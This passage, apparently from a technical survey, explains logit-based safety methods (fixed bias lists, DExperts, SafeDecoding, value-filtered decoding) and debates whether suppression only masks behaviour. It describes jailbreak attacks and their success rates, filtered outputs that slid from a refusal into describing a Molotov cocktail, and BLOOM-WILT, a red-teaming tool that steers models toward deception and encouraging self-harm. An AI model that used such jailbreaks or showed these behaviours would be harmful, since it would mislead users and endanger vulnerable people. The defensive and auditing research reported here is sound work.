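Exact splits are unlikely in practice, so Cohen and colleagues also define an approximate one. The list satisfies it with error ε if, for every reachable text, there is some c(h) for which

√( Σ [ln Z(h, v) − b(v) − c(h)]² ) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The worst text determines ε, however rare it is.

They then prove a lower bound on what the fixed list can achieve. Let R be the range of the score, T the number of tokens in a response, and V the variance of the score among the unmodified model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The gain in average score from adding the list is at least

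(V/R) · (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R · ε · √(T/8).

The first term is a lower bound on the gain from the ideal correction. It depends on variance because reweighting can only favour good responses that the model already sometimes produces. If a model always answers a prompt safely, or never does, the variance is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. In the proof, the weight on the score, 1/τ, grows from zero. As it grows, the average score rises at a rate equal to the score's current variance, which cannot shrink faster than a known exponential.

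The second term is the most that the operator can lose by using one list instead of the ideal correction. An error of ε makes the two sets of next-token probabilities differ by a KL divergence of at most ε²/4 at each step, which adds up to at most Tε²/4 over T steps. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event to ε√(T/8), and multiplying by R gives the limit on the difference in score. The guarantee is weaker for longer responses because small errors accumulate over more steps.

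The guarantee is very hard to obtain for safety. A score that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the first term is at most about 0.25 when τ = 0.2. The second term is about 6.1ε for a response of 300 tokens, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.04. In the "kill" example, the compromise bias has an error of about 1.12, which makes the second term 6.8, even though the score can change by at most 1.

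The compromise can still help. In the threat, it lowers the share of unsafe endings from 18.8 to 7.7 per cent if the unmodified model writes everything after the next word. The bound gives conditions under which a fixed list is certain to help, but it does not limit how much the list can help when those conditions are not met. Its measure of error is also conservative, because a mismatch on a token the model would almost never use counts as much as a mismatch on its most likely token.

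### Learning a list from results

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether software could learn a useful list without access to the model's weights. They measured accuracy and answer length, and left safety evaluation to future work. Even so, their experiment is the most direct test of what one list can do when software chooses every entry to maximize a score.

The method generates many responses from the unmodified model, scores each one, and picks random positions in it. At each position, it credits the token there with exp(r/τ) divided by the probability the model gave that token. The division stops common tokens from getting a high total merely by appearing often. For the same r, a token that had probability 0.01 gets a hundred times as much credit as one that had probability 1. Averaging each token's credits over all the sampled positions gives an estimate of its mean Z, and the bias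 is the logarithm of that estimate after some smoothing.

Averaging Z before taking the logarithm gives a milder bias than averaging the ideal corrections. With threats and computing questions equally common, the mean Z for "kill" is 81.3, so its bias would be about −0.59 relative to the other words. Its probability would be 0.12 in both texts. The harmless uses dominate the mean because their Z is much larger. When the condition for a single list holds exactly, the two methods give the same bias.

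Estimates for rare tokens are also unreliable, because they rest on a few appearances with very large weights. Only 28.5 per cent of the vocabulary appeared at the sampled positions, and Cohen and colleagues concede that some of the tokens the list promotes are artifacts of the data. This could matter a good deal for safety, because the method learns only from what the model produces, and a model that has already had safety training may seldom produce the worst words.

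The researchers measured accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring each response by whether its final answer was correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the learned list raised accuracy from 30.30 to 33.14 per cent, or 142 more correct answers out of 5,000, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.20 to 28.90 per cent, but this is only three more correct answers out of 45. A cruder version, in which groups of similar tokens shared 32 bias values, reached 24.40 per cent on GPQA, one more correct answer than the baseline.

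The comparison with fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA reached 31.11 per cent on GPQA, one more correct answer than with the list, and Cohen and colleagues found it stronger overall. It trained about 10 million numbers, compared with about 128,000 in the list. The more important difference is that LoRA can change how the network responds to each problem.

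The bound does not explain the accuracy results, because it assumes a score with a finite range and a model that samples its tokens. In these runs, a wrong answer scored minus infinity, and the model used greedy decoding. The infinite penalty does simplify Z. For any τ, exp(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Z is the probability that the answer will be correct.

Part of the gain may come from the model finishing its answers cleanly, with no improvement in its mathematics. Of the tokens in the biased model's answers, the bias made 137 more likely on average and 5,602 less likely. Two of the most strongly promoted were the end-of-text token and " Problem", both of which ended the response. The most suppressed included " Question", " Examples" and " Lesson", which tend to appear when a model stops solving the problem and starts writing a worksheet. Clean endings could also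 matter because the scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not extract an answer from it.

Some entries make sense only as averages. The list suppressed " Distance" and " Equation", presumably because those words appeared more often in wrong answers, and it suppressed names such as " Alice" and " Kevin". It promoted "AC", a label for the side of a triangle, and suppressed " AE". A list learned from safety scores could likewise penalize a harmless word because it often appears in bad responses, and the method cannot make an exception for sentences in which the word is needed.

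A second experiment rewarded short answers on MATH. The researchers chose settings that kept accuracy on a validation set close to the unmodified model's. The table gives the average length in tokens.

| Model | Unmodified | Learned list | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 315.78 | 299.32 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941.02 | 864.24 | 466.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018.12 | 1,017.61 | 275.94 |

The list shortened Gemma's answers by about 5 per cent and Llama's by 8 per cent, but had almost no effect on Qwen3's. The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and Qwen3 hit that limit nearly every time, with or without the list. LoRA shortened answers far more, though Gemma's average of 5.53 tokens is enough for a final answer but hardly any working.

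A fixed list suits length control relatively well, since ending an answer involves much the same tokens in every problem. Even so, the list suppressed " Check" and other words that introduce verification, because checking makes an answer longer. Whether a check justifies the extra length depends on whether the working contains a mistake, which a fixed list cannot take into account. As the researchers lowered τ to put more weight on brevity, answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but eventually the model stopped too early and accuracy fell.

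Knowing just the position in the response can help in choosing a bias, as an experiment on a related method shows. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to improve mathematical accuracy and added it to the activations after a model's last layer. No further layers process the vector, so it works much like a fixed bias, raising the logits of the same tokens at every step. Most of its effect was on the first token of the answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it made "To" more likely there, and adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

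In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured first token was "Step". Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt improved accuracy more than the trained vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because its effect could not be confined to the first position and so disturbed the later steps.

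## The case for corrections computed at each step

Starting an answer with "Step" helped Llama 3.1, but the word hindered it later in the answer. A fixed bias is the same at both positions, while software that recalculates the bias at each step can adjust it. Such software can also suppress "kill" in a threat but allow it in advice about a computer program. People who favour context-dependent control expect most of the safety benefit to come from adjusting the bias to context.

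Nobody can calculate the ideal correction for a real model, so each method substitutes something more practical. DExperts uses the difference between the predictions of two small models, and SafeDecoding uses a copy of the model with extra safety training. Value-filtered decoding estimates the value function directly and blocks any token that scores too low.

### Subtracting a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on public comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One copy, the expert, learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. The other, the anti-expert, learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. While a third model writes, all three read the text so far, and the software computes

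z'(v) = z(v) + α · (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, the software multiplies p(v) by (p⁺(v)/p⁻(v))^α and rescales the results to sum to one. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, so a token that is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert keeps only a quarter of its weight.

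Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the writing model gives "her" a probability of 0.30 and "his" 0.10. The expert gives the two words 0.10 and 0.20, the anti-expert gives them 0.20 and 0.10, and their probabilities match for every other word. The bias on "her" is then 2 × ln(0.10/0.20), or −1.39, and on "his" it is +1.39. After the softmax, the probability of "her" falls to 0.07 and that of "his" rises to 0.37.

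No sensible ban list would contain "her". If the text were "The cloakroom was closing, so he grabbed", the expert and the anti-expert would probably give "her" similar logits, so its bias would be close to zero.

The small models could also promote words that make no sense in the sentence. To prevent this, the software first applies top-p sampling to the writing model's own probabilities and adds the correction only to the tokens that remain.

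Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
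| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

The second row shows that the subtraction matters more than how non-toxic the expert is. When the expert generated text by itself, the text was only slightly less toxic than the unmodified model's and much less fluent, because the expert had learned to write like an online commenter. The anti-expert had learned the same habits, so the subtraction cancels most of them and leaves the features that distinguish toxic comments from the rest. In the "anti-expert only" version, the writing model replaced the expert, and toxicity still fell but perplexity doubled.

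If every prompt carried the same risk, the toxicity probabilities would mean that about 2.9 per cent of single continuations from the unmodified model were toxic, compared with about 0.5 per cent from the large pair. Neither text would be toxic in most pairs of continuations, which helps to explain why human raters saw a smaller difference than the classifier did. Given one continuation from each model, the raters judged the DExperts text less toxic 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic. They found the two equally fluent.

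DExperts needs the writing model's output probabilities but not its weights. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens for Ada, a version of GPT-3, but correcting those lowered Ada's toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. DExperts can also work with little training data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, it did about as well as GeDi.

These experiments concern models that produce abusive text by accident. The prompts were harmless, the outputs were short, and GPT-2 had received no safety training. Asking a modern chatbot for help with a crime presents a different problem, because the dangerous answer may be polite.

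### Blending in a safety-trained copy

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the next-token probabilities of Vicuna, a small chat model, under one such attack. "Sure" was by far the most probable first word, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open refusals, were still among the leading candidates. A correction could therefore bring out a refusal by making one of these refusal openings more probable.

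To find out which tokens to make more likely, the researchers made a more cautious copy of each model. They gave each model 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, collected two responses to each request, and used GPT-4 to discard any response that was not a refusal. Fine-tuning the copy on the remaining responses, at most 72, took less than a minute.

At each corrected step, the software goes down both models' lists of most probable tokens until the lists have at least five tokens in common. It then scores each shared token by

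P(v) = p(v) + w · (p_s(v) − p(v)),

where p comes from the original model, p_s comes from the cautious copy, and w is 3. It rescales the scores to sum to one and picks a token. Unlike DExperts, SafeDecoding mixes probabilities, not logits. It does this only for the first two tokens, because a response that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. After that, the original model writes alone.

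A weight of 3 exaggerates the difference between the two models. Suppose that under an attack the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.05, while the copy gives them 0.65 and 0.30. Both models prefer "Sure". The blend gives "Sure" a score of 0.90 + 3 × (0.65 − 0.90) = 0.15 and "I" a score of 0.05 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.80, so the response begins with "I". If refusing and complying were the only options and the original model gave refusal a probability of 0.05, the blend would refuse whenever the copy gave refusal more than 0.20. (A score can fall below zero, but this does no harm under greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used.)

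The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the change. HEx-PHI is a set of plain harmful requests. GCG adds a string of near-gibberish found by an optimization program, and AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception is a ready-made template.

| Prompts | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Dolphin |
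|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 17 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 89 → 51 |
| GCG | 100 → 4 | 32 → 0 | 96 → 24 |
| AutoDAN | 88 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 98 → 40 |
| PAIR | 88 → 4 | 18 → 4 | 82 → 64 |
| DeepInception | 100 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 100 → 100 |

Dolphin is an "uncensored" model that produced refusals for the training set only when given a special system prompt. Its poor results fit Cohen and colleagues' bound, which guarantees very little gain when a model almost never produces a good response. Even the improvements on Dolphin are uncertain. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the second figure comes from prompts made to attack Llama 2, and those prompts may have been less effective against Dolphin to begin with.

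Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the response contained any phrase from a list of refusals. This measure favours a method that acts on the opening words. They also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, the ratings agree with the counts, and the average rating under GCG fell from 4.70 to 1.12. They agree less well on another model, Guanaco, where the success rate of DeepInception fell from 100 to 2 per cent but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Some responses probably contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. The researchers acknowledge that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied, and the method does nothing after the second token.

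The method reduced the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to general instructions out of 10, Vicuna went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Vicuna's cautious copy scored 3.46 on its own because it refused many harmless requests. The combination probably scored higher largely because both models must rank a token highly before it can be chosen. Under a jailbreak, refusal words remain near the top of the original model's list, but after a request for a poem they are much further down and may never become candidates. But MT-Bench does not focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so its scores would not reveal a rise in refusals of those requests.

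Xu and colleagues also tried using the cautious copy as a classifier to detect attacks. On Vicuna, DeepInception still succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent against the blend. This shows that a model's next-token probabilities can reflect caution that is missing from its answer when it is asked to classify a prompt. The comparison is not evidence that filters are inferior in general, because the copy had been fine-tuned to refuse requests, not to classify them.

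### Banning tokens by their value

Both DExperts and SafeDecoding can change responses that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, set out to limit such unnecessary interventions, since any change risks making a response less helpful or less coherent. Their method uses the value function V, on the assumption that the unmodified model writes the rest. The operator chooses a threshold c, and the software samples from

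p_c(v) = p(v)/Z if V(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where V(v) is the value of the text after adding token v, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. In terms of logits, this is a token ban that the software draws up afresh at every step. The tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities. Of all the ways to avoid tokens below the threshold, this one moves the model's next-token distribution the least, as measured by KL divergence.

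In the earlier threat example, "kill" has a value of 0.10 and all the other words have a value of 0.99, so a threshold of 0.5 removes "kill". In the computing answer, every word has a value of 0.99, so "kill" keeps its probability of 0.20.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with the true value function never lowers the chance of a safe ending. They also prove that the chance of a safe ending is at least c at every point the filtered model can reach.

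Their assumptions imply an even stronger result: every completed response would be safe, even with a threshold of 0.01. A completed response is either safe or unsafe, so its value is 1 or 0, and the filter rejects any token that would bring the value to 0. The filter also would not run out of acceptable tokens partway through. The value of a text is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by probability, so if the text is at or above the threshold, at least one next token must keep it there. The filter could run out only at the first token, because a very dangerous prompt may leave no acceptable way to begin.

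A perfect value function would let an operator set a very low threshold and intervene only when the response was about to become irretrievably unsafe. Real systems need higher thresholds because they rely on estimated values, which may not fall until after harmful content has appeared.

### How many safe responses the filter disturbs

A higher threshold catches more trouble but also interrupts more responses that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses whose value ever drops below c is at most

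c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − s)/s,

where s is the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts that produced safe responses.

The proof treats the changing odds of an unsafe ending as a fair game and uses Ville's inequality, which limits how often a fair game can ever reach a large multiple of its starting stake. Simple counting gives the same answer. Suppose every prompt has a 95 per cent chance of a safe response, so that 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and 950 are safe. If c is 0.1, fewer than one in ten of the responses whose value drops below c will end safely, so this group has at least nine unsafe responses for every safe one. There are only 50 unsafe responses in total, so the group can contain at most 50/9, or about 5.6, safe ones, which is 0.6 per cent of the 950. If c is 0.5, the ratio is one to one, so the limit is 50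 safe responses, or 5.3 per cent.

Because the average covers only prompts that produced safe responses, it equals the total number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of safe ones, even if some prompts are riskier than others. The next table shows the resulting limits for models that are safe 95 per cent and 86 per cent of the time overall. The second figure is close to the rate on two of the paper's three test sets.

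| Threshold c | Limit if 95% are safe | Limit if 86% are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.3% | 38.0% |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | no limit |

The bound is most useful when the model is already fairly safe. It depends only on how often the filter intervenes, so replacing one word with a synonym counts as much as ruining the answer.

The proof depends on the true value function, and an estimate can fall below the threshold far more often than the true value does. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on 1,000 prompts that they did not use for training. They generate responses to these prompts, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimate that each received at any point. They then choose the highest threshold that would have disturbed at most a target share of these responses, such as 5 per cent.

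This guarantees the target rate on average even if the estimator is poor, provided that new safe responses resemble those in the calibration set. With a poor estimator, though, calibration will lower the threshold and the filter will miss more unsafe responses. Calibration does not restore the safety floor, which still requires the true value function.

### Hard thresholds and exponential reweighting

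The main alternative to the hard threshold is exponential reweighting, which changes each token's probability to

p(v) · exp(λ V(v)) / constant.

This is the rule from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, with λ in place of 1/τ. The rule is designed to produce a high average value, so a dangerous token can keep some probability if the other tokens are safe enough, whereas the filter requires each token to pass on its own.

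The difference is clearest when the model gives an unsafe token a very high probability. Suppose a jailbreak has raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.99, and "Sure" always leads to an unsafe ending while the alternatives always lead to a safe ending. With λ = 5, reweighting still leaves "Sure" with a probability of 0.40, whereas the filter removes it at any threshold above zero.

At harmless steps, reweighting makes more changes than the filter. Take a recipe in which "knife" has a probability of 0.20 and a value of 0.95, and every other word has a value of 0.99. Reweighting with λ = 5 lowers the probability of "knife" to 0.17, while a filter with c = 0.5 doesn't change it. Small shifts like this at hundreds of steps make the model very unlikely to write the same response as before. But reweighting also raises the probability of a word with a value of 0.99 relative to one with a value of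 0.55, while the filter allows both.

Errors in the estimated values also affect the two rules differently. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1, the error in the probability of any set of tokens under reweighting is at most 0.24 with λ = 5 and 0.46 with λ = 10. The filter makes no error if every token's true value is more than 0.1 from the threshold, because no estimate then falls on the wrong side. But if half of the acceptable probability belongs to tokens just above the threshold, the filter could wrongly exclude all of them, an error of 0.50. The filter is therefore more robust than reweighting when tokens divide clearly into safe and unsafe, but less robust in borderline text.

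Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the estimates. Across three sets of prompts and five noise levels, including zero, the filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. At the highest noise level, 94.5, 87.5 and 89.5 per cent of the filter's responses were harmless on the three sets, compared with 89.0, 79.5 and 87.0 per cent for reweighting.

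The comparison was not very demanding, however. The researchers ran reweighting at λ = 0.2 to match the filter's estimated threshold, and this was the weakest of the five settings in their main experiments. At that strength, the odds of a token certain to end safely rise by only 22 per cent against one certain to end unsafely. The noise results also cover only harmlessness, which a noisy filter could keep high by interrupting more of the responses that were already safe.

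### What the filter changed

The main experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google's 2026 series. The software draws one token from the model and keeps it if its estimated value reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

The next table gives results, in per cent, on two sets of prompts from safety research, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The target rate is the share of safe responses that the operator is willing to disturb. Without the filter, 84 per cent of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and 86 per cent of those to BeaverTails prompts were harmless.

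| Target rate | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 85.2 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 31.0 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 95.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 |

At a target rate of 5 per cent, the filter left most responses unchanged and did not raise the share of harmless ones. On HH-RLHF it changed about 17 per cent of responses. If it changed 5 per cent of the safe responses, they make up only about 4 of those 17 points. The other 13 must be responses that would have been unsafe, out of an unsafe total of 16. The calculation is rough because the figures come from samples of different sizes, but it suggests that the filter usually intervened in unsafe responses and that the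 new versions were usually unsafe too.

A low threshold makes this outcome likely. If the filter rejects a token with an estimated value of 0.05 and accepts one with 0.20, the response will probably still end unsafely. With perfect estimates, the filter would keep blocking unsafe continuations until the response ended safely, but when the estimates are imperfect, the harmful content eventually gets through.

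Substantial gains required a much higher target rate. At 45 per cent, the share of unsafe responses on HH-RLHF fell from 16 to 6.5 per cent, but more than half of all responses changed. The guarantee on unnecessary interventions still holds at this setting, but it allows interventions on up to 45 per cent of safe responses, so it does little to protect the model's ordinary behaviour.

The filter still preserved more of the unmodified model's responses than three other methods, which changed every response. These were exponential reweighting; ARGS, which adds a multiple of each token's value to its probability and picks the token with the highest total; and CARDS, which accepts or rejects candidate tokens with a probability that depends on their values. All three used the same value estimates as the filter. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses were closest in meaning to the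 unmodified model's. They were about as helpful as the other methods' responses or somewhat more helpful on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Part of the fall in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, from 50 to 42 per cent, must reflect successful refusals of harmful requests, because the model that graded helpfulness had instructions to ignore morality and judge only whether the user got what they wanted. If somebody asked how to carjack and received advice on avoiding carjackers, the response counted as unhelpful.

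The filter can change a response's direction in the middle of a sentence. One user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in a town. The original response warned against tampering with hydrants without "permission" and then gave a step-by-step guide for people who had it. The filtered response used "authorization" instead and went on to advise against the idea. The two words mean the same thing here, so a list of harmful words could not have justified choosing one over the other.

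By contrast, filtering made the response to a request about Molotov cocktails less safe. The model originally refused and suggested learning about history. The filtered response was the same refusal with a few harmless words changed, followed by a disclaimer about educational purposes and the start of a description of the device.

### Errors in the estimate and in its judge

The Molotov response shows what can happen when the value estimate is wrong. Einbinder and colleagues' estimator is a small neural network that takes the writing model's activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts from each collection, with 16 or 24 responses per prompt, each labeled for safety.

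The estimator was right about 93 per cent of the time, but this is less impressive than it seems because most responses were safe. Using its average score over the first quarter of each response, it identified about 70 per cent of the unsafe responses on HH-RLHF and 53 per cent on BeaverTails. A warning is most useful early, when the filter can still change what follows. The estimated probabilities were off by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the data and the position in the response, so the threshold c is better understood as a cut-off on a score than as a true probability of safety.

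The labels came from another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, acting as a judge. Einbinder and colleagues adjusted its instructions to bring its judgments closer to human opinion, and then agreed with it on 256 of 280 responses (91.4 per cent). An estimator trained on these labels also learns the judge's mistakes. For example, the instructions told the judge to label any response containing an explicit slur unsafe, even if the response quoted the word only to condemn it. A filter trained on such labels would steer a model away from explaining why a slur is offensive.

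The same judge graded the filtered responses. If it regularly missed some kind of harm, the estimator would learn to miss it too, and the final scores would not show the problem. Human ratings of the filtered responses would be a stronger test.

DExperts and SafeDecoding also depend on human or machine judgements. The anti-expert in DExperts can steer the model away only from what annotators of online comments marked as toxic, and Liu and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. The cautious copy of the model in SafeDecoding is trained on refusals that GPT-4 has approved.

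The experiments also do not show how much of the benefit depends on reading the context. The three papers measure reductions in toxicity and successful attacks relative to unmodified models and other kinds of defence, but none compares its method with a carefully chosen fixed list.

### The cost of auxiliary models

DExperts runs two extra models at every step. On the same hardware, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation alone, 0.186 seconds with a small pair of extra models and 0.334 seconds with a large pair. The small pair reduced toxicity at least as much, so the main benefit of the large pair was better fluency. The relative slowdown should be smaller when the main model is much bigger than the extra ones. All the models must share a vocabulary because DExperts combines their logits token by token.

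SafeDecoding avoids most of this extra computation by correcting only the first two tokens. It increased the average time per token by 7 per cent on Vicuna and 3 per cent on Llama 2. Stopping there has the weakness already described, since the original model can start complying from the third token.

Value-filtered decoding checks every token, but checking a token that passes adds little computation. The software runs the model on the extended text to estimate its value, and it would have needed the same calculation anyway to get the next logits. The extra computation comes from rejected tokens. On HH-RLHF, the speed was 68.9 tokens per second at a target rate of 5 per cent, 61.7 at 45 per cent and 44.7 at 85 per cent. At 85 per cent, the software often found no acceptable token in its 40 draws and used the least bad one.

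The larger burden is training the estimator before deployment, which required 80,000 to 120,000 labelled responses for each collection of prompts. An operator who changes the model or the definition of safety would have to repeat much of that work. The estimator also needs the model's activations, which companies do not normally provide to customers who use a model through an interface.

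## The case that suppression only masks the behaviour

All the methods described so far, from a simple token ban to value-filtered decoding, leave the model's weights unchanged. When an operator turns the correction off, the model writes as it did before. Sceptics therefore argue that logit control hides bad behaviour without removing it. Whether they are right depends partly on whether "behaviour" means a particular output, a tendency or a capability.

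### Output, tendency and capability

An output is text that the model has written. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model is capable of writing phishing emails if some prompt would get it to write a convincing one. Its propensity to write them is how often it does so across the requests it normally receives.

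Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* why tendencies need to be measured separately from capabilities. In their model of test results, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a language model with too little caution answers dangerous requests, and one with too much refuses harmless ones. In their experiments, tendencies estimated from one set of questions helped predict how a language model would do on other tasks. This suggests that we can check whether a safety measure has changed a tendency by looking for the change in situations the measure's designer did not have in mind.

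A model can have a capability that it rarely or never shows. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. Sceptics worry that suppression turns a visible behaviour into a latent one.

### Testing the argument

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Logit control leaves the weights unchanged.
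2. A model with unchanged weights keeps its capabilities and tendencies.
3. Whatever it keeps can appear again in other words, in another setting or for another user.
4. Therefore, logit control does not change the behaviour.

Suppression leaves the weights unchanged, but this matters less than it seems to, because a fixed bias has the same effect on outputs whether it is stored inside or outside the weights. The network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations. An operator could store the bias in that layer as an extra constant for each token, which would change the weights but give exactly the same probabilities as an external bias.

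The claim that capabilities and tendencies remain is true of the network alone, which computes the same logits for a given text whether or not software later alters them. But users deal with the network and the bias together. In the earlier example of a threat, a fixed bias on "kill" weakened the combined system's tendency to produce unsafe endings. A ban can also change the system's capabilities, because it limits what the model can write, and the model uses its earlier text as working notes.

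Several experiments have tested this on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In that working, words such as "wait" and "hmm" often come just before the model rechecks a step. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026) banned about 30 such words in two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, AIME covers competition mathematics, and GSM8K covers school arithmetic.

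| Test | 1.5B model | 1.5B with ban | 7B model | 7B with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The ban made the smaller model worse at mathematics but did little harm to the larger one, which also kept checking its work. According to another language model's classifications, almost all of the larger model's GSM8K responses that included checking without the ban still included it with the ban. In one response under the ban, the larger model wrote that it must have misunderstood something, reread the problem and changed its answer.

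Yu and colleagues also tried telling the models to avoid the words. On GSM8K, this made the larger model check its work much less often. But the instruction did not reliably remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro it could increase the use of "wait". The ban controlled the vocabulary better, but the instruction changed the model's behaviour more.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether such words matter. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) selected tokens from points in the reasoning where the model's activations carried the most information about the correct answer. Banning those tokens significantly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while banning others had little effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports hardly any loss of accuracy after lowering the logits of common words such as "wait" and "however". The results may differ because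 the experiments suppressed different tokens. A capability can survive a ban on words that merely accompany it, but may weaken if the model needs the banned words to perform the task.

A suppressed behaviour can also reappear, but this doesn't show that it will. A logit bias in one product does not protect users of another product that runs the same weights without it. Within the same product, the behaviour might return in a paraphrase, and how often that happens has to be measured. A model may also have a tendency that appears too rarely for ordinary testing to catch.

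### Using logits to bring out rare behaviour

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) used logit control to find such tendencies. It builds on BLOOM, a program in which one language model, the auditor, invents conversations that might provoke a given behaviour, plays the user, and scores the audited model's replies out of 10. BLOOM-WILT also lets the auditor revise its approach based on the scores of earlier attempts, and tilts the audited model's logits towards the behaviour.

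To calculate the tilt, the software runs the audited model on the conversation in two versions. One is the plain conversation. The other adds hidden instructions to show the behaviour and, in most cases, the opening words of a compliant reply. If p(v) is the probability of token v in the plain version and q(v) is its probability in the version with instructions, the software samples from

p(v) · q(v)^β / constant,

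where β sets the strength. Suppose the plain version gives a supportive word a probability of 0.90 and a harmful word 0.10, and the instructions reverse these figures. With β = 1.5, the harmful word's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.75. The software normally excludes any token for which p(v) is below 0.0001, so it cannot force in words that the unmodified model would practically never use.

Skapars and Manino audited four small chat models for eight behaviours. For each combination of model and behaviour, the auditor ran 100 scenarios with three exchanges each. The researchers gave ordinary BLOOM the same computing time, which it used to run every scenario eight times. They kept one conversation per scenario from each method, favouring high scores.

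The table gives average scores for three of the behaviours, as percentages of the maximum score. They are not the share of conversations in which the model misbehaved, and a conversation with no misbehaviour scores about 10. Political bias means taking a clear side on a contested issue. Self-harm means encouraging a distressed user towards self-harm, and deception means knowingly asserting something false to advance a goal.

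| Model | Political bias: BLOOM → BLOOM-WILT | Self-harm: BLOOM → BLOOM-WILT | Deception: BLOOM → BLOOM-WILT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6 → 99.5 | 83.3 → 99.9 | 86.3 → 98.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 79.6 → 98.6 | 50.3 → 99.7 | 88.8 → 92.5 |
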